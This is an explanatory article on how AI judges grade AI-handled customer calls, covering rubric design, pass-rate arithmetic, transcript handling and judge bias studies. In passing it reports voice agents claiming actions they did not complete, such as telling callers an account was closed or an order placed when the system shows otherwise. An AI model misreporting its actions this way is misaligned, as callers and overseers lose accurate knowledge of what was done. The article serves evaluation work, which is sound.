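# Automated quality scoring of AI-handled customer calls: how the scores are made and what they miss

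## What automated quality scoring is and what it replaces

In automated quality scoring of AI-handled calls, one AI system grades phone calls that another has handled. The system that handles the call, a voice agent, talks with the caller and can act in company systems, for instance by changing an address or booking an engineer. After the call, the other system, called the judge, reads the transcript or listens to the recording and grades the call against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. Each criterion is one question, such as whether the agent verified the caller's identity. Software averages the grades, and managers see the result on a dashboard, usually as a pass rate, the share of scored calls that the judge passed.

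Products of this kind are recent. People have been grading calls for much longer, and many conventions of automated scoring come from that older practice.

### One call from start to finish

A hypothetical energy supplier has a voice agent that answers 10,000 calls a week. Of these, 5,000 are about bills, 2,600 about meter readings, 2,000 about moving home and 400 about payment plans.

A customer calls a supplier to close an account before moving. A telephone service answers and starts recording. Speech recognition software turns the caller's words into text, and a language model reads that text along with the supplier's instructions and chooses the next step. It may ask for the moving date, or it may call a tool, a small program that sends a request to the supplier's account system and returns the reply. One request might look up the customer, and another might close the account on Friday.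 The model then writes its answer, and a synthetic voice speaks it. The process repeats until the call ends or a human takes over.

In *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services*, Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues (2026) describe a banking agent of this type that they built. The caller first hears a notice about recording. A version of Google's speech recognition made for the narrow frequency range of phone lines transcribes what the caller says. A Gemini model follows "playbooks", each a set of instructions for one task such as a balance inquiry, and small programs fetch the balance or block a card. Before a sensitive change, a tool checks the caller's PIN. Callers waited 1.12 seconds on average for a reply. After the call, the system logs the session, and Gemini writes a summary for compliance and support staff.

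Some agents lack these separate parts. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven voice agents on simulated bank calls. It distinguishes cascades, which chain recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice, from speech-to-speech systems, which centre on one model that takes in and produces sound.

With either design, a company can keep the recording, a transcript and the tool log, which lists the actions the agent requested in company systems and the replies it got. The company also has its own record, which is what the account system shows after the call. The transcript may contain the words "I've closed your account" whether the customer's account is closed or still open on Saturday.

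### From the stored call to the dashboard

The judge receives the transcript, sometimes with the recording or the tool log, and answers the rubric's questions one by one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced such a feature in *Amazon Connect Customer now uses generative AI to automatically evaluate self-service interactions* (2026), which gives the sample question "Were all of the customer issues resolved by the AI agent?" Managers write the questions in ordinary language. The judge returns each answer with its reasons and pointers to the relevant places in the transcript, and managers can read these call by call or in aggregate.

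Each company chooses how to combine the answers into a verdict. Many rubrics add up weighted marks but automatically fail any call that breaches one of a few criteria. Meyer and colleagues used a stricter scheme, in which an agent succeeded on a call only if it met every condition set for that call. Their judge read the conversation and the tool log as a single record.

The verdicts then appear on the dashboard alongside other numbers. For AI agents, AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides improved analytics and monitoring for AI agents* (2025) lists the number of calls they lead, the rate of hand-offs to humans, the number of conversational turns and the average handling time. All four describe the traffic and don't measure whether callers got what they rang for. The pass rate is meant to measure that, and on the energy supplier's dashboard it is 94 percent.

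### How people graded calls

Trained reviewers typically audit under 5 percent of calls, according to Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. The three work at Observe.AI, which sells call-scoring software, but the figure fits the rules of at least one large operation. CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, set the procedure in a 2023 manual for the contractors who answer calls from doctors and hospitals. A reviewer grades five random calls a month for each member of staff, using an official scorecard. Someone who takes 40 calls a day would have well under 1 percent of them reviewed.

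The scorecard covers knowledge, customer skills and adherence to privacy law. At least 93 percent of the monitored calls must score "Yes". Reviewers hold monthly calibration sessions to keep their marking consistent. An independent monitoring firm also grades audio and video recordings of calls. CMS calculates a quality rate by dividing the number of the firm's scorecards marked "Passed" by the total number it completed, the same way a modern dashboard calculates a pass rate.

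COPC Inc., a consultancy with its own standard for contact centres, surveyed executives for *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022). About 63 percent said their organisations picked calls at random, while 25 percent said they let the reviewer choose, which makes the average score hard to interpret. Eighty-nine percent said they used calibration.

Software had taken over some of this work before language models became judges. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) describes scoring by logical rules, such as a check for both a greeting and a permission. Supervisors reported a 15 percent improvement in the quality of the process over manual sampling and grading. Such rules work well for set phrases but poorly for judging whether the agent understood the problem, because people can show understanding in many ways. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User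 Scale* (2026) gives this as a main reason to use a language model with an explicit rubric, along with the method's ability to scale to thousands of conversations.

### The case for automation

The most obvious gain from automated scoring is coverage. A 5 percent sample of the energy supplier's calls would include about 20 of the 400 weekly calls about payment plans, too few for reviewers to notice anything but a gross problem. Carefully reviewing every call by hand is impractical. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that its reviewers got through 10 to 15 AI-handled conversations in a six-hour day. At that pace the supplier would need about 130 to 200 full-time reviewers. The reviewers in the paper traced every speech recognition error and compared each call with an ideal version, so filling in an ordinary scorecard would be faster, but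 probably not fast enough to make reviewing every call practical.

Companies report large increases in coverage. The financial firm Empower takes about 10 million calls a year, and Ortiz, Baham and colleagues report in *How Empower scaled contact center quality assurance with Amazon Connect* that its review capacity rose twentyfold. They work for Empower, the software vendor and a consultancy, so they all have an interest in the project looking good. The figure is still easy to believe, given how few calls people can review.

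Automated scoring can also be faster. Under the CMS rules, reviewers have until the tenth of the following month to enter their scores, so a mistake on 1 December might not reach the database until 10 January. A model can grade a call soon after it ends. If a software update has broken something, catching the problem early could spare several weeks of callers the same fault.

Applying a single standard is also a valid argument for automated scoring, though it needs more care. Human reviewers disagree, which is why teams hold calibration sessions. In one set of telecom conversations, Singh and colleagues had three trained people count how many turns the agent took to recover from an error. Their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0, although the three were close on several other measures. Using one automated judge with one rubric at least removes differences between reviewers, and the same form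 can be used across languages. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer expands automated performance evaluations to Malay* (2026) describes English evaluations of conversations held in Malay.

But a single judge can apply its standard unevenly. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 transcripts of calls handled by human staff and changed details that should not affect the grade, such as the staff member's name. Across 18 language models, between 5.4 and 13.0 percent of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped.

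McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that largely automated review could be more than 90 percent accurate, against 70 to 80 percent for manual scoring, and could cut the cost of review by more than half. The consultancy bases this on its "early work" and gives no method. Finding that human reviewers are wrong about a quarter of the time requires a separate set of correct scores, and McKinsey doesn't say who decided those scores or how. The estimate is best read as a claim by a firm that advises on such projects. Even if it is right, an accuracy figure leaves out a good deal, as the arithmetic further on shows.

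### Why a scorecard for human staff fits a voice agent poorly

Companies that automate the grading often start from the form they already use for human agents. The software vendor 3CLogic (2026) says that many organisations audit AI calls by hand or export the transcripts to tools meant for human agents, though the claim comes from a press release for a competing product. Forms written specifically for AI agents can also keep criteria from human-agent forms. One of the six questions on the sample form in AWS's *Performance evaluations of self-service interactions in Amazon Connect* is whether the AI agent was "rude or aggressive" at any point.

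Asking whether the agent was courteous is useful when scoring human staff, because people get tired and some callers are unpleasant. A language model instructed to be courteous is courteous on nearly every call, including those where it gives a wrong answer. Nearly every call therefore gets the marks for courtesy, which raise the weighted total of failed calls as well as good ones.

The first question on the sample form is whether the call ended without a transfer to a human. Contact centres use the term "containment" for the share of calls that end this way. A caller who gave up counts towards containment just as much as one whose problem the AI agent solved.

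Sampling by staff member also stops working for voice agents. Reviewing five calls a month per person makes sense when staff have different weaknesses. A voice agent is in effect one employee who takes every call, so the same rule would give the energy supplier five reviewed calls out of more than 40,000. Its mistakes also tend to recur in particular situations. Meyer and colleagues ran 100 scenarios three times on each of their eleven agents, or 33 calls per scenario. The agents failed four scenarios on all 33 calls and passed three on all 33. In another, a caller demanded a replacement card but refused to have the old one frozen first, which bank policy required. The agents handled it correctly in one of 33 calls.

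The repetition is not perfect, and chance plays some part, since one agent's success rate moved by 17 points between runs of the same scenarios. Still, a human team would be unlikely to produce such a pattern unless everyone had the same bad training. A review programme for voice agents has to look for types of call that go wrong, rather than for individuals who need coaching, as older programmes did.

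A third difficulty is that a judge with only a transcript has less to go on than a reviewer with a screen recording. In COPC's survey, 41 percent of executives said their organisations captured the screens of the staff they monitored, which would let a reviewer see someone type the wrong date. McKinsey itself lists generative AI's limited ability to verify data it does not see as a risk. 3CLogic advertises a check that required actions, such as updating a ticket, really took place. Such a check addresses a weakness of transcript grading, whether or not 3CLogic's product works well.

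### Reading a 94 percent pass rate

Suppose that careful reviewers, with the recordings and the company records in front of them, go back over 100 calls that the judge has already graded. They find that ten of the calls truly failed. The counts might come out like this:

| | Judge flags the call | Judge passes the call | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Call truly failed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Call was truly good | 2 | 88 | 90 |
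| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Prevalence is the true share of calls that failed, here 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of failed calls that the judge flags, here 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. Specificity is the share of good calls that the judge passes, here 88 out of 90, or about 98 percent.

Papers use "sensitivity" and "specificity" differently. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats a correct response as the positive result, while a contact centre looks for failures. The paper's "sensitivity" is therefore the share of good responses that the judge accepts, which a contact centre would call specificity.

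This judge correctly identifies four failed calls and 88 good ones, so it is right about 92 of the 100 calls. It would meet a promise of more than 90 percent accuracy while missing six of the ten failed calls. A program that passed every call without reading it would be 90 percent accurate. When most calls are good, accuracy mainly reflects how the judge treats good calls, so a company that wants to find failures needs to know the sensitivity.

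The energy supplier's managers see only the bottom row of such a table. Of their 10,000 calls, the judge passed 9,400 and flagged 600. If the proportions in the table held for the supplier, 1,000 calls a week would be failing and the judge would be passing 600 of them. But the pass rate would also be 94 percent if only 600 calls had failed and the judge had flagged exactly those, or if 2,000 had failed and the judge had caught 100 of them and wrongly flagged 500 good calls. The managers also can't tell from the pass rate whether the missed failures are scattered across the 5,000 calls about bills or concentrated in the 400 about payment plans.

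## Writing a rubric that can record the failures that matter

A pass rate can reveal only failures that the rubric covers. If the energy supplier's rubric has no question about payment plans, the judge can pass 400 faulty payment-plan calls a week and still apply the rubric perfectly, so buying a better judge doesn't help. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of rubrics for legal work, starts from the problem that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion its rubric lacks.

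Such gaps are likely when a company starts from its old scorecard for human staff. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues list "Did the agent greet the customer?" as a typical question. It is easy to answer, but callers are unlikely to complain about a missing greeting. A list of things that go wrong on calls is a better starting point.

### From failures to questions

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends reading real conversations before writing any detailed rubric. A reviewer who knows the business writes free-form notes on whatever makes the product less useful, then groups similar notes and counts each group. Reviewers who begin with a checklist can become so absorbed in its items that they overlook everything else. Their idea of a good conversation also changes as they read.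 In one of the guide's examples, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, exactly as company policy requires, and only after reading several of these conversations does the reviewer realise how frustrating the process is for customers.

Husain and Shankar's guide suggests reading at least 30 conversations without AI help and about 100 in all, and continuing as long as new kinds of failure turn up. They present this as opinion drawn from practice. The energy supplier would do better to draw a separate batch for each type of call, because only about four of 100 randomly drawn calls would be about payment plans.

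A language model can also propose failures in minutes, which makes it useful for lengthening the list, but someone who knows the company's complaints should choose among them. Husain, in *Claude's new auto eval tool* (2026), describes trying a tool from the AI company Anthropic on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool suggested several possible failures and asked the user to pick one before the user had read any conversations. Husain thought the suggestions were impressive and included real problems with voice calls and hand-offs to humans, but it was hard to know which ones mattered. *The Coverage Selection Gap* likewise attributes the weakness of model-written rubrics mainly to how models choose among candidate criteria rather than to a shortage of candidates.

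Some failures don't have to be discovered because a rule already defines them. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, requires suppliers to take all reasonable steps to find out what a customer in difficulty can pay, and to take this into account when setting instalments. Ofgem set out this condition in *Modification of the standard conditions of all electricity supply licences* (2023), where it also tells suppliers to monitor how staff agree repayment rates, "using call listening and other techniques". A supplier can write rubric questions from these rules before its voice agent takes its first call.

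Each failure then becomes a question about something observable. Suppose the agent proposes an instalment without finding out what the caller can afford. The rubric could ask, "Before proposing an amount, did the agent ask what the caller could afford?" This leaves much less room for disagreement than "Did the agent handle the caller's finances appropriately?", where one reviewer might pass the call because the agent sounded sympathetic and another might fail it because the instalment was high. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests checking a task of this kind by asking whether two experts working independently would reach the same verdict.

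Exact wording matters for AI judges too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) documents judges overlooking requirements in the rubric and enforcing others that it didn't contain. In one case, the rubric required a programmer's AI assistant to combine similar software tests. The judge found some combined tests and marked the criterion as met, although other repetitive tests remained. A judge could make the same error with a question such as "Did the agent explain the terms of the plan?" by answering yes after finding only one term in the transcript.

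The obvious remedy is to ask about one failure at a time. The Anthropic tool that Husain tried had built a single check for call transfers that covered four failures:

- asking the caller to confirm more than once, or not at all
- saying something between the caller's consent and the transfer
- talking during or after the transfer
- describing the software aloud, for instance by announcing that it was "triggering" a transfer

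A fail on this check would not show which of the four had occurred. Husain also thought that ordinary code could detect the last three, so only the first would need a language model.

Criteria can be split too finely, though. In *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, Wu describes how the grocery delivery company Instacart grades its text support chats on true-or-false criteria in five groups. The LLM judge had trouble separating closely related criteria, so one fault could make a chat fail several of them. Instacart accepted some overlap and uses the judge's written reasons to identify the main problem. It makes sense to stop splitting when two failures would call for the same repair.

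### Evidence, and two more answers

The rubric also needs to name the evidence that settles each question. Anthropic's guide combines several sources of evidence in its example of a text or voice agent handling a refund. A judge reads the conversation to decide whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Software checks the log for an identity check and a refund of no more than $100, and another check tests whether the refund and the support ticket have the right status in the company's system.

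These sources can disagree. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of AI assistants, warns its judge that an assistant may treat an order as placed when the tool call has failed. The judge must confirm that the order went through before marking the criterion as met.

Naming the tool log as evidence risks over-specifying the steps an agent must take. Anthropic found that tests requiring an exact sequence of tool calls were too brittle, because agents often find valid approaches the designers had not foreseen. Most criteria should be based on the result. A rubric should require a particular order only where a rule does, as when the agent must verify a caller before reading out a balance.

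A first rubric for the energy supplier's payment-plan calls might contain these six questions, alongside the identity check and anything else that applies to every call:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Before proposing an amount, did the agent ask what the caller could afford? | Transcript |
| 2. Was the agreed instalment no higher than the figure the caller gave? | Recording for the caller's figure, company record for the instalment |
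| 3. Did the agent state how much each payment would be? | Transcript |
| 4. Did the agent state when the caller would finish repaying the debt? | Transcript |
| 5. Did the agent explain what to do if the caller could not make a payment? | Transcript |
| 6. Does the account show the plan that the caller agreed to? | Transcript and company record |

Answering the second question requires the recording because speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty", and the transcript would then show the agent agreeing to what the caller had apparently offered.

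The rubric needs two answers besides yes and no. If the caller and the agent never agreed a plan, the last five questions are "not applicable". If they did agree a plan but the caller's figure is inaudible, the answer to the second question is "cannot tell". Merging the two loses useful information, because a run of "cannot tell" answers is a sign that evidence is missing, for example because the connection to the account system is failing. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent an answer.

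Someone still has to decide how "cannot tell" affects the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes a software framework for this kind of grading, gives four options: leave the criterion out, count it as zero, give partial credit or count it as a fail. The choice can decide whether a call passes. Suppose a payment-plan call gets four yeses, one no and one "cannot tell", all six questions count equally, and the pass mark is 80 percent. The call passes with four out of five if the uncertain answer is left out, but fails with four out of six, or 67 percent, if it counts as zero. For a question as serious as the sixth, it is probably better to send the call to a person.

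### Yes or no, or a rating from 1 to 5

All six questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas many scorecards use ratings. Ratings seem to carry more information and can show gradual improvement, but according to the hamel.dev guide, reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and often choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. Detecting a real change in an average rating also takes more calls. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of language models, describes a related problem. The team tried to write a description for each of five levels, but for some criteria the distinctions were too fine even for experts to apply, so the team made those criteria yes-or-no. Wu reports that yes-or-no scoring at Instacart was more consistent than a scale from 1 to 10 and closer to human judgment, but gives no figures for the comparison.

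Rao and Callison-Burch had a Gemini model grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, the model matched the reference answer 87 percent of the time. On four criteria with rating scales, it matched exactly only 38 to 58 percent of the time, although it came within one step in 85 to 93 percent of cases. But guessing also produces more exact matches with two options than with five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for the rating of how natural the chatbot sounded. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated kappa differently for the two types of criterion, and they warn against concluding from these results that yes-or-no questions are generally better than ratings.

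*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests AI agents on biomedical research questions, reports a larger improvement. Replacing free-form scores on a few abstract dimensions with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between different AI judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The checklist allowed "partial" as well as "met" and "not met", so the gain can't come from yes-or-no answers alone. Its developers attribute the gain to fixing the list before grading, so that every judge answered the same questions. They had not yet compared the judges with human experts.

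However, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people rating written text were more consistent with fine-grained scales than with yes-or-no answers. In the paper's own experiment, twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed with the students best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. The experiment did not include yes-or-no questions, so it only helps a company that has already decided to use ratings.

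There is a strong case for yes-or-no questions on matters of fact. The agent either stated the end date or didn't, so a 3 out of 5 would be meaningless. Patience and conciseness come in degrees, and a short scale may suit them. Instacart found conciseness hard to grade even with a true-or-false question, and keeps it only as a rough check for large or unexpected changes. Managers who want to see gradual improvement on factual matters can count how many required terms an agent states, since three out of four is better than two. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a much larger use of yes-or-no criteria in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with 48,562 of them, all written by physicians.

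### An ordering agent whose rubric left out half the failures

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent whose rubric had the wrong questions. All three work at Lumivate, the company behind the agent. The agent takes food and drink orders in text conversations for brands in South-East Asia. It searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places an order once the customer explicitly confirms.

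For the study, a program generated conversations with the agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. Each had five to nine customer turns, in English or Mandarin, and followed one of 34 scenario types, such as a large group order or a cancellation. An AI judge gave every conversation a pass or fail on three broad criteria, which the paper calls axes: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge could also add a note describing a suspected bug. A separate release check gave the verdict that could stop a faulty version from going out.

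People then read the complete conversations, including the agent's tool calls. They recorded a "pattern" only when the same misbehaviour recurred across several conversations, scenarios or languages. They confirmed 30 patterns:

| Kind of failure | Patterns | Matching axis |
|---|---:|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or what the customer was referring to | 8 | None |
| Errors of knowledge or tool use | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
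| Wrong tone or language, invented claims | 7 | Brand voice |
| Breaking limits, such as the need for confirmation | 3 | None |
| Failing to recover, for instance after a cancelled request for a human | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

The rubric had no axis for 15 of the 30 patterns. It had no place to record a wrong cart, even though the agent's job is to get orders right.

The judge nevertheless wrote about such problems often. It added a bug note to 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Of those 114, 113 ended up under "brand voice", the only axis vague enough to take them, so anyone looking at the scores would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone.

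None of the 125 notes could have led to a failed release check, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. It did not use the rubric scores. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

The company therefore needed to fix both the rubric and the release check. Even with a perfect rubric, it would still have counted zero quality failures, because the check didn't use the rubric's scores. If it had only connected the existing rubric to the check, some conversations would have failed, but the company would have gone looking for a problem with tone.

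In the paper's first batch, people found nine patterns and the automated process caught two. In the second, the release check passed all 100 conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects. A third batch produced 147 suspected problems, of which 85 survived a second reviewer's attempt to refute them, and again the check had not reported them as failures. Zhang and colleagues call the share caught the judge's recall, but their headline figures mostly measure the release check and give little indication of how well the model could recognise a fault.

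#### Errors that span several turns

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the judge did worst on errors that don't show in a single turn. A made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language is visible in one turn, but to see that the agent has added an unrequested item to the cart, the judge has to compare the cart with what the customer said earlier.

In one of the paper's three case studies, a customer asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would first check the cart for dairy. Each message might look fine by itself, since the agent can confirm an order politely and promptly. The danger is visible only if the judge connects the allergy with the items already in the cart. The judge recorded no failure and labelled the case "brand voice".

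The example is persuasive, but the evidence for the general claim is weaker. The paper rates the chance of catching each kind of error from "medium" down to roughly "none", without giving counts. The judge also wrote 105 notes about confirmation and related limits, which are mostly errors that span turns, so it seems to have detected many of them, even if it could not categorize them properly.

#### How far the findings reach

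The analysis of the 220 conversations did not check the judge's bug notes against human verdicts. In a smaller exercise, two people independently read 80 of the generated conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so at least one reader found a defect in 16 conversations, or 20 percent. The judge had written bug notes on 57 percent of the 220. The two sets of conversations may differ, and the readers clearly missed some defects, but a gap this wide suggests that many of the notes were false alarms.

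In the same exercise, the two human reviewers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations. Because most conversations had no defect, they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, though with so few defects the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.83. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Human review therefore undercounts defects too, and the count of 23 in the second batch came from a single analyst.

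The study also covers only one company's agent on one brand, and the program that generated the conversations was designed to favour difficult ones, so the judge would probably do better on ordinary traffic. The counts are small, and two out of nine is compatible with a true catch rate between 6 and 55 percent. The paper applies a correction formula to estimate how many defects such a check would miss, but describes the result as only a rough illustration. These limits do not affect the finding about the design, because the rubric and the code show that there was no axis for a wrong cart and that the release check did not use the axes.

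Zhang and colleagues propose several untested remedies. They would add axes for tracking the order, respecting limits, recovery and safety, and let a breach of these fail the release check. They would also show the judge the cart before and after each turn. They predict that the new axes alone would label failures correctly but catch few additional errors that span turns. They also suggest letting a bug note fail a conversation, which looks risky because it would have failed 125 of the 220 conversations.

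### Testing the rubric against known failures

A company can look for the same two faults in its own scoring before it trusts the pass rate. It needs a list of real failures, taken from complaints, incident reports and calls that staff had to put right. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures when testing an agent, and a similar number would do here. For each failure, someone finds the question it breaches, assumes that everything else on the call went well, and works out the verdict, which doesn't require AI.

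In one complaint to the energy supplier, the agent had confirmed a payment plan that never appeared on the account. The sixth question above covers this, but with all six questions weighted equally and a pass mark of 80 percent, the call still scores five out of six, or 83 percent, and passes. Under this rubric, a call with any single breach passes, even if the breach is an instalment of twice what the caller could afford. To prevent this, the supplier would have to make the most serious breaches automatic fails.

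In the second complaint, the agent set up a direct debit for a caller who had expected to pay by card. Ofgem's licence condition requires that customers understand how much they are repaying, how the supplier will collect it, when the debt will end and what to do if they run into difficulty. The rubric's six questions cover all of these except the method of payment.

The third caller was worried about keeping up with payments, and the agent never mentioned debt advice. Ofgem requires suppliers to make customers aware of it in that situation, and again no question covers it. Adding two questions fills both gaps, but every question added to an equally weighted rubric makes each failure count for less. The score of a call with one breach rises to seven out of eight, or 88 percent.

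Some companies skip the arithmetic and ask the judge for an overall verdict after considering the criteria. The test then has no definite answer, because the rubric does not determine which breaches outweigh which merits. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which examines such judgments when a judge picks the better of two answers, found that a judge can agree well with people while silently trading one criterion against another, such as safety against brevity. Better reasoning helps a judge follow rules but cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric omits, so the supplier has to write down which breaches fail a call.

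The paper exercise would still have missed one of Lumivate's faults if its managers had assumed that the release check used the scores. So the company should also take a few recordings of calls known to have failed, run them through the live scoring system and see whether the final verdict changes. One conversation with a known cart error would have shown that the check wasn't using the scores.

A list of complaints contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. A caller whose plan was never saved may not find out for months, and other callers give up without complaining. That is a reason to keep reading new calls of each type after the rubric is finished. The rules can change too. In its *Debt strategy update*, Ofgem makes it a priority to standardise how suppliers assess what customers can afford, which could mean rewriting the first two of the supplier's questions.

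## Turning a call into a score

Once it has a rubric, a company still has to decide how to prepare each transcript, what to show the judge, and how to combine the judge's answers into a score. Companies often accept a vendor's default settings for these choices, and some of those settings can turn a failed call into a pass.

### Preparing the transcript

A voice agent built as a cascade produces a transcript during the call, since its language model needs the caller's words as text. Reusing that transcript costs nothing, and it shows the words the agent acted on, which helps explain what it did next. But the judge then inherits the agent's mishearings, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". Transcribing the recording again with different software costs more, but the software can use the whole call as context and take longer, since no caller is waiting. Comparing the two transcripts wherever the caller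 gives an amount or a date would expose some mistakes.

The transcript also has to show who said what. This is easy when the phone system records the caller and the agent on separate channels. With a single mixed recording, software has to tell the voices apart, and a mistake can reverse a verdict. For example, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used a rubric question about whether the agent disclosed details such as the customer's date of birth before the customer gave them. If the software attributes the caller's words to the agent, a proper identity check looks like a privacy breach.

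Callers give out names, addresses and card numbers, and a company may want to remove these before the judge reads the transcript. Deleting every number is safest for privacy, but on a payment-plan call it would also delete the instalment amount. Replacing each item with a label such as "date of birth" preserves the evidence that the agent asked and the caller answered. The label doesn't show whether the date was right, but ordinary software can check the date against the account first and pass the result to the judge. A company could also leave the transcript intact and run the judge on its own computers, which keeps all the evidence but leaves sensitive data in one more place.

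### What the judge should and shouldn't see

The judge needs the question, the permitted answers, the transcript and any rules the question depends on. In *Automated scoring options in evaluation forms*, Genesys, which sells contact-centre software, says its product automatically builds the judge's instructions from the form's text, including the help text under each question. The help text can affect the answer. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* gives the example "Did the agent attempt to validate the customer's identity?" and suggests adding that agents must ask for a membership ID and postal code before dealing with the customer's questions. Without this, a judge might accept the customer's name alone. Because the question is about an attempt, the answer would be yes even if the caller gave the wrong postal code and the agent carried on.

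Both vendors advise companies to use the AI judge only for questions that the transcript can answer. This is sensible if the judge has only the transcript, but a company that followed this advice would drop the question of whether the account shows the agreed payment plan. It can keep the question by giving the judge more evidence or by having ordinary software check the account. *Evaluation Forms*, from another vendor, Kore.ai, describes how the judge can read both parts of a call that an AI agent hands to a human. The human's part may reveal what the AI agent got wrong.

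Some additions make the judge worse. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested how irrelevant details sway a judge, they also added information that wasn't part of the call, such as the staff member's past scores. They used 30 yes-or-no questions from real scorecards. When a change affected the wording of the call, another model checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and human reviewers confirmed this for at least 98 percent of the transcripts that passed. Averaged across the 18 models, some of the changes had these effects:

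| What changed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (the model graded the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Staff member's name, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Expressions of empathy | 7.9% |
| Staff member's past scores | 9.0% |
| Customer's status, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Notes from the staff member's past coaching | 16.4% |

The coaching notes were remarks such as "needs to improve empathy". They described earlier calls, so they were irrelevant to the one the judge was scoring.

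A voice agent gets no coaching, but a company could give its judge something similar, such as last month's pass rate or the agent's own summary of the call. If the agent wrote that it had set up a payment plan, the judge might miss that it hadn't. The study didn't test summaries, so this is a guess, but leaving them out does no harm. Telling the judge to ignore irrelevant information is less effective. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tried this with eight models, the flip rate fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points for seven of them and rose slightly for the other.

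Grading the same call twice is a poor test of whether irrelevant changes to a transcript affect the grading. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answers every time it graded an unchanged transcript, yet irrelevant changes flipped 10.6 percent of its answers. All 18 models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be steadier, but a company can run the same experiment on its own judge.

#### Does a polite voice agent get easier marks?

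The study gives little evidence that judges reward politeness with a pass, which would matter because voice agents are polite on nearly every call. The flip rate for politeness is 6.9 percent, only about three points above the rate for regrading the same transcript, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe the models as unexpectedly robust to changes in style. The flip rate also counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether politeness turned fails into passes or passes into fails.

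There are some reasons for caution. In a second set of 1,200 shorter, artificial transcripts graded by eight of the models, the rates were 7.7 percent for politeness, 9.6 percent for empathy and 10.9 percent for formality. Human staff differ in style, so any bias affects some of them more than others, but a voice agent sounds much the same on all 10,000 calls. A software update that only made it sound warmer could shift the overall pass rate. The energy supplier could check for this by taking calls that truly failed, making only the agent's apologies warmer or cooler, and counting how many verdicts changed in each direction.

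### Asking the questions

A company can put all the questions to the judge in one request or send a separate request for each. A single request is cheaper because the judge processes the transcript only once. But one misreading can affect several answers, and a low mark on one question may lead the judge to score the next more harshly. Separate requests also let the company use a different model, or ordinary code, for each question.

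Separate requests cost little. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) estimate that the models they accessed online cost $0.09 to $1.73 per thousand requests. At those prices, asking ten questions about each of the energy supplier's 10,000 calls would cost about $9 to $173 a week. Some of the requests in the paper were short, so full calls would cost somewhat more.

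Three researchers at Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software, tested 22 models on data from real contact centres. Thirteen were ordinary language models, and nine were "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a probability instead of writing text. Two of the tasks resemble filling in a scorecard. One had 1,036 yes-or-no questions about service quality in 187 calls, and the other had 2,938 questions about whether the agent carried out a required step, such as verifying the caller's identity. A third task was to choose the outcome of a call from 30 labels, such as "issue resolved" or "transferred".

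| Task | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Service quality, yes or no | 88.1% | 73.0% |
| Required steps, yes or no | 87.5% | 74.7% |
| Call outcome, 30 labels | 55.2% | 27.1% |

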